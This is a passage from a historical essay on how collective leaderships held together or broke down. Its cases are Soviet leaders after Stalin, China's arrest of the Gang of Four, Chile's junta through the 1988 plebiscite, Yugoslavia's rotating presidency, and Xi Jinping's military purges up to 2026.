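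The officers were holding Beria in a building full of his own guards, so they waited until nightfall to smuggle him out by car, according to History Today's *Lavrenti Beria Executed*, and eventually locked him in an underground bunker. Moskalenko brought two tank divisions into the capital, and troops surrounded the MVD's buildings.

The Central Committee did not meet to approve Beria's arrest until July. One member said he had learned of it the day before. Party rules gave Beria the right to be present when the committee judged him, but his colleagues kept him away. Khrushchev told the committee that Beria would have finished them off if they had revealed their plan. That explains why they arrested him by surprise, but not why they kept him from the meeting, since by July he was in a bunker and commanded nobody. They more likely feared what he would say about them. Moskalenko, who had arrested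 Beria, also sat on the special court that sentenced him to death in December.

Scholars dispute whether Beria's arrest was a military coup. The political scientist Brian Taylor argues that the officers had every reason to think the party and government had given them a legitimate order. Torigian disagrees because the Presidium had no power to expel a member, let alone have soldiers seize him. But he accepts that the officers acted at the politicians' invitation, and that the plotters cared a great deal about having Malenkov, the premier, on their side.

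### Zhukov's dismissal, October 1957

The leaders then reduced the power of the secret police, and in 1954 they put state security under a committee that the party controlled more closely. The army now had fewer armed rivals, and Zhukov became defense minister in 1955. During the crisis of June 1957, he told the Presidium that the army would not support removing the party's leaders. By one account, he also told Khrushchev that he was ready to arrest the Presidium members who opposed Khrushchev.

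Zhukov was a valuable ally to Khrushchev, but a defence minister with enough power to save the party leader could presumably also remove him. In early October, Khrushchev's government sent Zhukov on a long visit to Yugoslavia and Albania. While he was away, the Presidium turned senior officers against him, and it dismissed him as minister on the day he returned. The Central Committee then removed him from the Presidium and from the Central Committee itself. His accusers said that he had weakened the party's control over the army, encouraged a cult of himself and set up a school for saboteurs without the Central Committee's knowledge.

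Torigian notes that Zhukov generally supported Khrushchev's policies. He thinks the power Zhukov had shown in June disturbed Khrushchev, and that Zhukov was neither able nor willing to fight back. Zhukov's authority over the army came with his office, and some of his fellow marshals were glad to see him go. Most of the Central Committee had sided with him in June, but almost nobody did in October.

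The two men who had commanded the most armed force in Moscow both lost their positions. Each frightened his colleagues enough to unite them against him, but could not use his men against all of them at once. Khrushchev, a party official who had to rely on others for troops, won both times.

### The Gang of Four's arrest, October 1976

Mao died on September 9, 1976. His chosen successor was Hua Guofeng, the premier and the party's first vice chairman. The other three members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, were Marshal Ye Jianying, Zhang Chunqiao and Wang Hongwen. Zhang and Wang were allied with Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and the propagandist Yao Wenyuan. These four owed their prominence to the Cultural Revolution, Mao's decade-long campaign against much of his party's leadership, and many senior officials and officers hated them for it.

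Hua could probably have won a vote in the Politburo. Of its thirteen members in Beijing, four belonged to the Gang and at least six, including Hua, backed the plan against the Gang. But the Gang could then have appealed to the Central Committee. Ye and Chen Yun, another party veteran, went through the committee's membership several times and were not sure of winning there. When the Politburo member Wu De suggested settling the matter at a meeting, a colleague asked whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. Wu did, and recounted the events of June 1957. Hua's allies had learned from those events not to give the Gang time to summon the Central Committee.

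Formal rank gave the Gang of Four little control over the army. Zhang headed its political department, but when he got the job he asked his daughter who would listen to him there. Only Wang had been a soldier, and he had played the clarinet in a military band. Their best hope of armed support was the Shanghai militia, far from Beijing.

Hua instead used the Central Guards Bureau, which protected the party's leaders and answered to Wang Dongxing, a member of the Politburo. On October 6 Hua called Zhang, Wang Hongwen and Yao to a Standing Committee meeting in Huairen Hall, inside the leaders' compound. According to the online 8964 Museum, the three arrived separately, and Hua's group read each of them an order that took effect immediately. Other guards seized Jiang at her home. She wrote to Hua asking whether the Central Committee had really decided this.

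The Politburo learned of the Gang of Four's arrests only afterward, that same night, when Wang Dongxing told its members that the Gang had been preparing a coup. The accusation also appears in *"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited*, which treats the affair as a fight over the succession between two factions. Torigian thinks the accusation was untrue, but that Hua may have believed it.

Hua would probably not have risked the arrests without the army's support, though the army did not make them. Ye told a senior general to stay by his telephone and keep control of the services, and soldiers of the Beijing garrison helped take over the national radio and television stations. The Gang's allies in Shanghai talked of fighting. A week after the arrests, Ma Tianshui, one of the city's leaders, told them the militia could not resist the army, and they gave up.

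Hua now led the party, the government and the armed forces, but soldiers did not necessarily respect him. At an army celebration on August 1, 1977, a giant portrait of Deng Xiaoping, who had returned to work less than a month earlier, appeared on the stage, and the whole audience stood and applauded. The party leadership declared the episode a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked it for doing so. Deng had helped command some of the largest campaigns of the civil war, while Hua was a much younger man whom Mao had promoted. The episode is Torigian's best evidence that prestige matters, and it suggests that prestige and force are hard to separate, because a commander's reputation affects whether soldiers obey.

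### Chile's junta, 1973–1990

Leaders in Moscow and Beijing had to find out whom the soldiers would obey, but the four men who took power in Chile each commanded their own forces. Augusto Pinochet of the army, José Toribio Merino of the navy, Gustavo Leigh of the air force and César Mendoza of the national police, the Carabineros, overthrew President Salvador Allende on September 11, 1973, and formed a junta.

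The members of Chile's military junta first expected to take turns leading it. But Pinochet commanded the army, the largest service, and the others agreed to decrees that made his position permanent. In June 1974 they gave executive power to the junta's president, and in December they gave Pinochet the title of President of the Republic. He also had the DINA, the new secret police, which in practice reported to him.

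The other commanders still ran their own services, and the junta made the laws, which needed the consent of all four members. That veto mattered around 1977, when Pinochet tried to combine executive and legislative power in his own hands and Leigh and Merino stopped him.

Leigh lost his own veto a year later. In July 1978 he told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule. On July 24 Pinochet, Merino and Mendoza removed him under a clause in the junta's statute meant for members who could no longer serve, although he was still able to. Army troops took up positions around air force bases, and Leigh did not resist. The three gave his command to Fernando Matthei, passing over more senior officers, and nearly all the other air force generals retired or resigned.

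The unanimity rule protected Leigh only while the other junta members counted him as a member. Pinochet still needed Merino's and Mendoza's support to remove him. They kept the rule, which they had more reason to defend than a colleague who had publicly broken ranks.

### What the other commanders refused in 1988

Chile's 1980 constitution called for a plebiscite in 1988, in which Chileans would vote yes or no on a single candidate chosen by the commanders. The commanders chose Pinochet, who lost on October 5 by 54.7 percent to 43.

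Pinochet had not planned to accept defeat in Chile's 1988 plebiscite. According to the National Security Archive (2018), an American institute that publishes declassified documents, his supporters meant to stage street violence as a pretext for cancelling the vote. The plan needed crowds, but the Carabineros, the national police, refused an order to lift their cordon in the capital, and the crowds did not come.

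*Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a US Defense Intelligence Agency report, describes what followed. The government had stopped sending the other commanders the official results, so they relied on the opposition's count. On his way into the presidential palace, Matthei told reporters that the "no" side seemed to have won, to limit what Pinochet could do. The meeting began at 1:05 a.m. Pinochet was furious. He had a document ready for the others to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused twice. Rodolfo Stange, who now led the Carabineros, and Humberto Gordon, the army's representative, also refused. The meeting was so tense that one of Pinochet's officials collapsed with the beginnings of a heart attack.

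The report is marked as not finally evaluated intelligence, and some of it seems to come from a person Matthei confided in, which may be why Matthei is its hero. It does not record Merino's answer. Still, two of the refusals are striking, because Gordon was Pinochet's subordinate in the army and Matthei owed his seat to Pinochet's removal of Leigh. A leader who fills a vacancy usually gains a vote, but Matthei had by then commanded a separate service for ten years and had its interests to consider.

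Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, argues that Chile was never a one-man dictatorship. He had believed otherwise until he read the junta's verbatim minutes, which a retired officer lent him. He concluded that the commanders had used the unanimity rule to stop any one of them from controlling the law, and that the 1980 constitution was a compromise among them. The constitution also created a court that ruled against the junta. When the commanders agreed, however, the courts did little to protect other Chileans from killing and torture.

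Barros was arguing against the well-established view that the junta was a rubber stamp and the constitution a device for keeping Pinochet in office. Karen Remmer, Arturo Valenzuela and other scholars held this view, building on the work of Genaro Arriagada, who had shown how Pinochet manipulated the army's promotion and retirement rules to end the careers of possible rivals. The two sides are partly describing different institutions. Pinochet did dominate the army and the executive, and Leigh's fall shows that he could remove a fellow commander if the other two agreed. But he still needed his colleagues, or he would not have brought them a document to sign at one in the morning. On that evidence, Barros is right that Pinochet fell short of one-person rule.

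The junta may not deserve all the credit for honoring the result of the 1988 plebiscite. American officials had warned Chilean officers against canceling the vote, the opposition had its own count, and Pinochet had lost by more than 800,000 votes. The commanders might have acted differently if the margin had been narrow.

### When separate forces protected the group

Dividing armed force between organizations was not enough to preserve collective leadership. In 1953 the Soviet army and the large police force were under different men, which let one group of leaders use the army against Beria, the head of the police. That may have saved them from him, but it did not stop Khrushchev from dominating them later, because in 1957 he could call on both the defense minister and the KGB chairman. In China the army and the guard unit were on the same side from the start.

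Collective rule could fail even when each member had his own troops, as the Roman triumvirs did. Lepidus's soldiers could go over to Octavian in an afternoon. Chilean sailors and airmen belonged to permanent services with their own officers, bases and traditions, so an army general could not simply take command of them. When Leigh was removed, the air force got a new commander and kept its seat on the junta.

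The contenders also needed different amounts of cooperation. Beria's enemies and Hua needed a few dozen reliable men to control a few rooms for an evening. Reversing the result would then have meant starting a civil war, which hardly anyone was willing to do. Pinochet needed the other services to help him hold the capital against voters who had just rejected him, and his colleagues could stop him by declining to sign. Separate commands gave much better protection against a plan that needed everyone's cooperation than against a quick arrest.

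## Yugoslavia's rotating presidency, 1980–1991

Yugoslavia's presidency consisted of eight civilians who jointly commanded one army, whereas Chile's four commanders each had their own forces. Each of the eight represented one of the federation's six republics (Serbia, Croatia, Slovenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Macedonia and Montenegro) or one of the two self-governing provinces within Serbia, Vojvodina and Kosovo. Josip Broz Tito had led the federation since the Second World War, and no other politician had comparable authority across it.

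The collective presidency dates from 1971, according to the introduction to *Od mira do rata*, an edition of its records (Nikolić and Petrović, 2011). Tito said that many people abroad expected Yugoslavia to fall apart when he went, and he wanted a group to take over his powers so that nobody would fight over them. The introduction also quotes a less flattering explanation, that he wanted to keep his colleague Edvard Kardelj from succeeding him. The first version had 23 members and proved unwieldy. The 1974 constitution cut it to nine, one from each republic and province plus the head of the federal Communist party. It also let Tito remain president without a time limit, so the rotation began only when he died in May 1980.

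Each republic or province chose its own member of the presidency for a five-year term. The chair passed every year to a member from another republic or province, and whoever held it could do little more than call and run meetings. Only the presidency as a whole could order the army into action in peacetime, and the defense minister answered to it. Most citizens did not know who their head of state was. Nikolić and Petrović judge that the quick rotation stopped anyone from accumulating personal power but made the state less stable.

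In the early 1980s the presidency's members seldom outvoted one another. They were all senior Communists and usually confirmed what party bodies had already agreed. But they increasingly behaved like ambassadors from their republics, and when the federal party broke apart at its congress in January 1990, they lost their common place to settle disputes.

By then the presidency had also shrunk from nine members to eight, because a constitutional amendment of November 1988 removed the party's representative. A majority still required five votes, so four members could now block a decision.

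### How one vote became four

Slobodan Milošević, who took control of Serbia's Communist party in the late 1980s, gained votes in the presidency by replacing the governments that chose its members, though he was never a member himself. In 1988 his supporters began street protests, officially against corrupt bureaucrats. Crowds forced out the leaders of Vojvodina in October and those of Montenegro in January 1989. Milošević's allies took over in both places.

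Kosovo was harder for Slobodan Milošević to take over because most of its people were Albanians who opposed him. After two popular Albanian leaders lost their posts, mass protests broke out, and in February 1989 the federal presidency imposed a state of emergency. The next month Kosovo's assembly, with armored vehicles outside, approved changes that gave Serbia much more control over the province. Serbia dissolved that assembly in July 1990, and in September a new Serbian constitution ended most of the autonomy of both provinces.

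But Serbia kept the provinces' seats in the presidency. Its leaders could now usually count on four of the eight votes: those of Serbia, Vojvodina, Kosovo and Montenegro.

In February 1990 the army asked the presidency to let it intervene in Kosovo again, and only Janez Drnovšek of Slovenia voted no. The members from Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia supported the use of force in a province whose vote they would need a year later, much as Bukharin had helped Stalin expel Trotsky and Zinoviev.

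Kosovo's member, Riza Sapundžiju, sided with Serbia unwillingly. Stjepan Mesić, who represented Croatia from 1990, later recalled asking him how he could vote against the interests of his own province. Sapundžiju answered that if he voted against Serbia's proposals even once, he would not be there for the next session.

### Jović's diary

Much of the evidence about how these votes worked comes from Borisav Jović, Serbia's member, who held the chair from May 1990 and published his diary in 1995. According to *Borisav Jović*, a summary of his testimony by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the diary describes more than a hundred meetings with Milošević. Jović told the tribunal in 2003 that nobody could take an important decision in Serbia without Milošević, even when Jović had replaced him as president of the ruling Socialist Party.

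Jović was not a neutral witness. Prosecutors had questioned him as a suspect, though they never charged him, and in court he blamed Yugoslavia's collapse mainly on the republics that left. His diary also tends to show the generals proposing drastic steps while Milošević listens. But it contains much that embarrassed his own side, and Milošević dismissed him from the party leadership after it appeared. The diary is most convincing where his opponents remember the same events. The tribunal's judges never gave a final ruling on Milošević's part in these events because he died in March 2006, after 467 days of trial, according to *Transitional Justice* by the Helsinki Committee for Human Rights in Serbia.

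### The sessions of March 1991

By early 1991 Slovenia and Croatia had elected non-Communist governments that were moving toward independence and building their own armed forces. On March 9 large crowds protested against Milošević in Belgrade, the capital of both Serbia and Yugoslavia. Officials telephoned the presidency's members for consent to use the army. Drnovšek writes in *Escape from Hell* that he and Mesić refused and the others agreed. Jović wrote in a diary entry, quoted in Peščanik's *The Break-up of Yugoslavia, Part II*, that he ordered the defense minister, General Veljko Kadijević, to put troops on the streets.

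Three days later Jović summoned the members to a joint session with the generals, at about two hours' notice. A bus took them to a freezing military command post, where a camera filmed them. Mesić wondered whether the army had arrested them. Drnovšek feared a coup, so he stayed in Slovenia and announced that he was voting no.

Kadijević asked for a state of emergency throughout Yugoslavia, the mobilization of some army units and the disarming of forces the army considered illegal. He also proposed referendums in republics that wanted to leave and a new constitution within six months. Jović saw that he had no majority for an emergency, so he got the generals to drop that part and keep the mobilization, then asked the members one by one.

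| Member | Represented | March 12 | March 14 and 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borisav Jović | Serbia | Yes | Yes |
| Jugoslav Kostić | Vojvodina | Yes | Yes |
| Nenad Bućin | Montenegro | Yes | Yes |
| Riza Sapundžiju | Kosovo | Yes | No |
| Stjepan Mesić | Croatia | No | No |
| Vasil Tupurkovski | Macedonia | No | No |
| Janez Drnovšek | Slovenia | Absent, declared no | No |
| Bogić Bogićević | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Did not agree | No |

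The first day's column relies partly on Tupurkovski's memory, because no complete transcript is available. In the version Nikolić and Petrović pieced together, Sapundžiju asks only whether this is the right moment. Jović replies, "So you accept?", and no answer follows. Tupurkovski remembered Sapundžiju voting yes, which was the fourth vote in favor.

Bogićević's turn to vote came last. Tupurkovski recalled that Bogićević sat in silence while Jović shouted at him to vote for or against. In the reconstructed record, Bogićević says he cannot accept the decision as worded. Either way, Jović did not get a fifth vote and announced that the proposal had failed.

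Bogićević was a Serb, so the generals may well have hoped for his support. He later explained that nobody had attacked Yugoslavia and that he would not send conscripts to fight their own country's people. He said that Jović telephoned him in tears between the sessions and that old acquaintances hinted he could have a villa. He also told Drnovšek of threats to kill his family. But the Serbian leadership could not dismiss him, because he owed his seat to Bosnia, where he had won a popular vote in 1989 before the assembly confirmed him.

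Five votes might not have been enough. Under the presidency's rules, ordinary decisions needed a majority of the members present, which was four of the seven in the room. Several kinds of decision needed two-thirds of all eight members, or six votes, and Nikolić and Petrović note that these included temporary emergency measures. Jović did not claim that four votes were sufficient, and Tupurkovski remembered five as the target.

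Kadijević had the troops to act without a vote, but Jović's diary suggests why he wanted one. According to the diary, Kadijević told Jović and Milošević on March 13 that the army would stage a coup whatever the presidency decided. Approval would give the army cover for the first 48 hours, while it mobilized. Otherwise, the presidency might meet during those hours and dismiss the generals. In January, Drnovšek had found that a legal objection carried weight with Kadijević, who avoided acting without a law or presidency decision behind him.

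Kadijević also flew secretly to Moscow to learn whether the Soviet Union would help if Western countries intervened. According to both his memoirs and Jović's diary, he made the trip and came back without a promise of support.

Drnovšek attended the next two sessions and Sapundžiju changed sides, so the generals lost by five votes to three on both days. Jović then tried to stop the presidency from functioning. On March 14 he announced that he, Bućin and Kostić would no longer help command the army. He said the supreme command could no longer do its job because some decisions needed six votes. Drnovšek replied that Jović could resign but could not dissolve the presidency. Jović resigned on television on the evening of March 15, and Bućin and Kostić followed the next day. Jović wrote in his diary that he meant to leave the army room to act.

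Sieyès had used the same method in 1799, when three resignations left the French Directory without a quorum. But in Belgrade five members remained, exactly a quorum. Drnovšek writes that the presidency could not have met if he had stayed at home. On March 16 all five met under Mesić, the vice-chair, without microphones or a stenographer. Tupurkovski then told reporters that the presidency was still working and that the resignations did not count until a parliament accepted them.

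The next evening, according to Jović's diary, the generals told him and Milošević about their plans, none of which amounted to a coup. Tupurkovski thought the meeting of the five had stopped the generals, because the army could no longer claim to be filling a power vacuum. Drnovšek gave more weight to Kadijević's indecision and to foreign pressure. The Soviet answer probably mattered too, but it came before the last two sessions, and Kadijević was still threatening to act on his own when they ended.

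Within days the Serbian Assembly refused Jović's resignation, with only 17 votes against him and four abstentions, according to Deseret News' *Serbian Assembly Rejects Resignation*. It also removed Sapundžiju, who had defied Serbia's leaders, and gave Kosovo's seat to Sejdo Bajramović, whom Drnovšek considered a puppet. It justified this by saying that Kosovo no longer had an assembly to decide for itself, though Serbia had dissolved that assembly the year before. Jugoslav Kostić withdrew his resignation, and Branko Kostić took Bućin's place, according to *The Chronology of Disintegration*. Serbia's leaders had lost every vote that week, but they again had four allies in the presidency.

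### The blocked chair and the "rump" presidency

Mesić was due to take the chair on May 15, 1991, under the yearly rotation. The members still had to elect him, which had always been a formality. Serbia and the two provinces voted against him, and Montenegro's new member abstained. Mesić received four votes, one short of the five he needed, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, and a second attempt also failed. Serbia's allies could block Mesić without agreeing on another candidate. While they withheld their votes, Yugoslavia had no head of state and its army had no functioning commander in chief.

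Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on June 25, and two days later the army was fighting in Slovenia, under a federal government order to secure the borders. On June 30, with European mediators in Belgrade, Serbia's side finally let Mesić chair the presidency. The body had been paralyzed for six weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times. The presidency told Slovenia to restore federal control of the border and return captured soldiers and weapons, but the Slovenes refused.

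Mesić had no more control over the army than over Slovenia. On September 11, with the army fighting in Croatia and increasingly siding with the Serbs there, he ordered its units back to their barracks. Kadijević rejected the order the next day, and Mesić could not get a majority of the presidency to support it.

On October 3 the members from Serbia, Montenegro, Vojvodina and Kosovo met without the other four and declared that they could act as the whole presidency. People soon called this group, led by Branko Kostić, the "rump" presidency. The four justified the move by citing an imminent danger of war. The constitution let the presidency declare such a danger and then issue decrees on matters that normally belonged to the federal parliament. The four said that in these conditions the members who attended could decide by majority.

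The war in Croatia did not make four of the presidency's eight members a majority. The existing rules also required a two-thirds vote, or six members, to adopt new rules of procedure, so four votes were not enough. The absent members did not accept the four's decisions, and the European Community refused to recognize them. The army, however, continued to treat the four as its lawful commanders.

### How far Milošević's control went

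Even the rump presidency did not always do what Milošević wanted. In the transcript published by ICTY (2003), Jović describes how Branko Kostić drew up a list of generals to retire in the spring of 1992, including Serbia's defense minister. Kostić did not consult Milošević, though he should have, because Jović was abroad and the rules entitled the president of a republic to sit in for an absent member. Milošević was furious, but the retirement stood, and the minister stayed in his job as a civilian.

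Jović also testified that the presidency had only loose control over the army. He denied that the presidency had approved a plan to advance toward Zagreb, the Croatian capital, which General Života Panić described in an interview. Jović had an interest in denying this because he had been one of the army's legal commanders, but the presidency's dealings with Kadijević in 1991 make his claim of loose control believable.

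Milošević may not have wanted to rule all of Yugoslavia by then. In diary entries from January 1991 that a prosecutor read in court, he favors letting Croatia secede while the army holds the areas where Serbs lived. The historian Marko Attila Hoare argues that Serbia's leaders planned to push Slovenia and a smaller Croatia out of the federation, whereas Kadijević would have preferred a coup that restored a centralized Yugoslavia. If Hoare is right, four votes gave Milošević most of what he needed, because they could stop the presidency from restraining the army even when they could not authorize the army to act.

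Milošević never gained sole rule over the presidency, because Yugoslavia broke up first. Croatia, Slovenia, Macedonia and Bosnia (which later adopted its own rotating presidency) all left. Serbia and Montenegro formed a smaller federation in April 1992, and the old presidency ceased to exist soon afterward. Unlike Stalin's defeated colleagues, the leaders of the Yugoslav republics had their own territory, parliaments, police and voters, so they could respond to the capture of the presidency by leaving the state.

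## China's collective leadership and its end under Xi Jinping, 1978–2026

Unlike the leaders of Yugoslavia's republics, China's leaders had no territorial power bases of their own. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, they had to find ways to restrain one another inside the Communist Party. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had more influence than Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, although Hua still held all the top posts.

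### Deng's rules

In *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, a 1980 speech to the Politburo, Deng described what he thought had gone wrong under Mao. Party committees had taken over nearly every decision, and a few of their secretaries, above all the first secretary, decided for everyone else. Members seldom voted, though the party was supposed to follow majority rule. Many leaders held several posts at once and did not have to retire.

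Deng blamed institutions more than Mao's character. He said that sound institutions could restrain bad people, while unsound ones could push good people in the wrong direction. Mao had once remarked that Stalin's abuses would have been impossible in Britain, France or the United States. Deng complained that Mao had understood this but still had not solved the problem in China.

The CIA's *China*, a paper on Deng's political system, describes him as relying heavily on the new party and state constitutions of 1982 to make collective leadership last. The party abolished the post of chairman, which Mao and Hua had held, making the general secretary its top official. The state constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The party constitution denied officials a right to life tenure but set no limit on the number of terms for the general secretary or for the chairman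 of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

The term limit therefore applied only to the presidency, which was largely ceremonial. The limit became more important after Jiang Zemin came to hold all three posts in 1993. If the same person was expected to hold all three, a limit on one suggested when that person should give up the others.

Other restraints were customs. From 2002, leaders aged 68 or over at a party congress were supposed to leave the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, though the party never published this as a rule. The committee's members, who numbered nine between 2002 and 2012, also divided the work. The premier managed the economy, for example, and another member supervised the police and courts. A general secretary who wanted to direct the police had to go through that member, who had considerable freedom to build a private following.

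Leaders also began to hand over power while they were still in good health. In 2002 Jiang passed the party leadership to Hu Jintao but kept the chairmanship of the military commission for two more years. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) think this left Hu hamstrung (*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*). In November 2012 Hu handed both posts to Xi Jinping at the same time.

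### How real the rules were

Many scholars regarded these arrangements as institutions. Alice Miller described a system of checks that Deng had built to stop any leader, especially the general secretary, from dominating the rest. Carl Minzner wrote that Deng, unlike Mao, never practiced one-man rule. Torigian quotes both in *China's leadership power increasingly concentrated*, an essay from late 2016, and calls the idea that Deng restrained top leaders a myth.

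Torigian reads Deng's 1980 speech as a move against Hua. Deng used the speech to announce that Hua would give up the premiership, and he needed a principle to justify this. Two people who knew Deng well, the party theorist Deng Liqun and the new premier, Zhao Ziyang, later said that Hua had been the target. The party stopped distributing the speech in October 1980, as strikes were spreading in Communist Poland.

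Deng also rejected a plan for real equality among the top leaders. Hu Yaobang, who replaced Hua as party leader, wanted a presidium whose members would each have one vote and take turns running its meetings, much as Swiss federal councillors do. Deng preferred a leadership with a "core", and said he had been the core of his own generation. In 1987 he plainly broke party rules to remove Hu Yaobang. In 1989 he removed Hu's successor, Zhao, who had opposed using force against the protesters in Tiananmen Square.

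The Standing Committee hardly functioned in those years. After Zhao became acting general secretary in 1987, the party elder Chen Yun asked him why it never met. Zhao replied that he was "just a big secretary" and that Chen should first discuss a meeting with Deng. Later that year Deng left the committee but remained chairman of the military commission. The party had to amend its constitution to let him do so, and the Central Committee secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to him. In 1992, when he held no senior post, he displayed his ties to the army and threatened to remove Jiang.

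Some historians think other elders kept Deng in check. Yang Jisheng describes the politics of the 1980s as having "twin peaks", Deng and Chen. Torigian answers that Chen was ill for much of the decade and could not stop Deng's main economic reforms, and that Deng often avoided meetings so that Chen would have no chance to argue with him. But Torigian accepts that Deng left everyday decisions to others and made promotions more orderly.

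This evidence is strong on Deng himself, but he died in 1997, and nobody after him could command the army by reputation alone. Country Studies' *The Politics of Modernization* describes doubts, raised while he was still in charge, that the top leaders could reach a consensus without someone of his stature. They more or less managed to for fifteen years after his death. Jiang and Hu Jintao both retired, and neither could dictate the membership of the Standing Committee.

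Even under collective leadership, the rules tended to suit whoever was strongest. In 1997 the leaders adopted an age limit of 70, which retired Jiang's rival Qiao Shi, who was 72. Jiang stayed, although he was 71. In 2002 the limit fell to 68, which retired another of his rivals, Li Ruihuan, who was 68. Deng had chosen Hu Jintao as a future leader in 1992, so the 2012 succession was the only one in which Deng had no say.

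By 2012 the leadership was split between officials who owed their careers to Jiang and officials closer to Hu, and neither side could shut out the other. Xi was acceptable to both. This balance probably restrained the general secretary more than any written rule did, but a leader who could break up both networks would end it.

### Xi's steps, 2012–2022

In Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data, leaders usually began by promoting loyal officers. Xi's first conspicuous move was to remove people, though each removal also gave him a post to fill. The anti-corruption campaign that began in late 2012 soon reached men whom earlier leaders would have left alone. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the police as a member of the Standing Committee until 2012, to life in prison. He was the first former member of that committee to be imprisoned for corruption.

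Lin and colleagues count two former vice chairmen of the military commission and two of its sitting members among those who fell in Xi's first five years. In July 2017 the party also removed Sun Zhengcai, one of two younger Politburo members regarded as possible successors to Xi. Corruption was common enough that investigators could find a case against almost anyone, so Xi did not need to accuse colleagues of opposing him in order to remove them.

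Between late 2013 and early 2014, Xi also created and chaired a National Security Commission and high-level party groups for economic reform and internet policy. These bodies took over questions that the premier or other Standing Committee members would previously have handled. His colleagues kept their titles and seats, but Xi could now settle a matter before it reached them, in a body whose agenda he controlled.

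He then reorganized the army. In 2015 and 2016 he broke up the four general departments that had long run it and replaced seven military regions with five theater commands. Orders now went straight from the military commission to the theater commands, as Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias explain in *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, a collection of essays from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Xi also cut the commission from eleven seats to seven. In January 2018 the commission, which had shared command of the paramilitary police with the government, took sole command.

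In October 2016 the Central Committee named Xi the "core" of the leadership, a title Hu Jintao never received. It carried no defined powers, but it made open disagreement with Xi look like disloyalty to the party. Torigian sees the title as a return to Deng's practice. Also that October, a party official dismissed the retirement age of 68 as "folklore".

At the congress of October 2017, Xi did not present a successor. He had joined the Standing Committee in 2007, five years before he became leader, but none of the members chosen in 2017 was young enough to take over in 2022 and serve two terms under the usual age limit. The party also stopped using the straw polls of senior officials that had helped it choose Politburo members in 2007 and 2012. Xi and other leaders instead interviewed officials one at a time, so only they knew how much support each candidate had.

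On February 25, 2018, the party announced that it wanted to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the change two weeks later by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions and one invalid ballot. Officials argued that the presidency should match the posts of party leader and military chairman, which had never had term limits. Xi could lawfully have kept those two posts without the amendment, but he would have had to hand over the presidency in 2023, and officials would have started courting the next president years earlier.

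The leadership chosen in October 2022 ended what was left of the balance between networks. Xi, then 69, began a third term as party leader, and General Zhang Youxia kept his Politburo seat at 72. Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both 67, could have stayed on the Standing Committee under the old custom, but they left. All four newcomers to the seven-member committee were Xi's allies, and the two other members who stayed had served him loyally, so he could expect to have all the votes he needed for any decision.

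### The military commission shrinks to two

The Central Military Commission that took office in October 2022 consisted of Xi and six generals. By late 2026 only Xi and one general were left.

| Member in 2022 | Role | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled from the party in September |
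| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Last seen in public in March 2025, expelled that October |
| Li Shangfu | Defense minister from March 2023 | Dismissed in October 2023, expelled in 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled in September |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

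Under what the party calls the chairman responsibility system, the commission's chairman has the final say, so the generals could never have outvoted Xi and he did not need these vacancies to win votes. But the generals ran the staff, political and discipline departments and knew what was happening in the forces, and officers all over the country owed their promotions to them. In Llanos and colleagues' terms, they had little authority over Xi but some ability to monitor him, and a few might have been able to organize resistance.

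Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising. His father had been a close friend of Xi's father, and Zhang himself had fought in the 1979 border war with Vietnam. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced that he and Liu were under investigation. According to Lin and colleagues, the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, then accused them of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman.

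The formal steps took another nine months. China has both a party and a state military commission, which normally have the same members, but the party commission holds the real power. On August 28 the legislature's standing committee removed both men from the state commission without giving a reason, according to *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026). At the same session, the committee also removed Zhong Shaojun, who had been Xi's aide for many years, from his seat in the legislature.

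On September 21 the Politburo approved the expulsion of Zhang and Liu from the party and the military, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Associated Press' *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) lists disloyalty, helping others win promotion and taking "an enormous amount of money" among the official charges. Their cases went to military prosecutors. Easy Mandarin News' *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli Expelled from the Party and the Military* (2026) notes that the authorities published neither the sums nor the evidence. They also accused the two generals of forming a small group with others, a charge that recalls Lenin's ban on factions.

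Zhang and Liu belonged to the Central Committee, which has to review any punishment of its members. The committee met from October 26 to 29 and confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, the most on record according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reported that they included civilians such as Ma Xingrui, who had joined the Politburo in 2022, and the diplomat Liu Jianchao. The 2022 congress elected 205 full members to the committee. Only 162 full members attended this meeting, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). They unanimously endorsed the Politburo's work and declared that the party had removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military".

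China's Central Committee is formally as powerful as the Soviet one that kept Khrushchev in power in 1957, and under the party constitution it alone can choose members of the military commission. It elected Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which had no military members, but did not fill the commission's five empty seats. Wu (2026) notes in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* that Zhang also holds a post in military discipline. Czin and Matthias describe him as the officer who oversaw the investigations into all his former colleagues on the commission.

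### How many officers have gone

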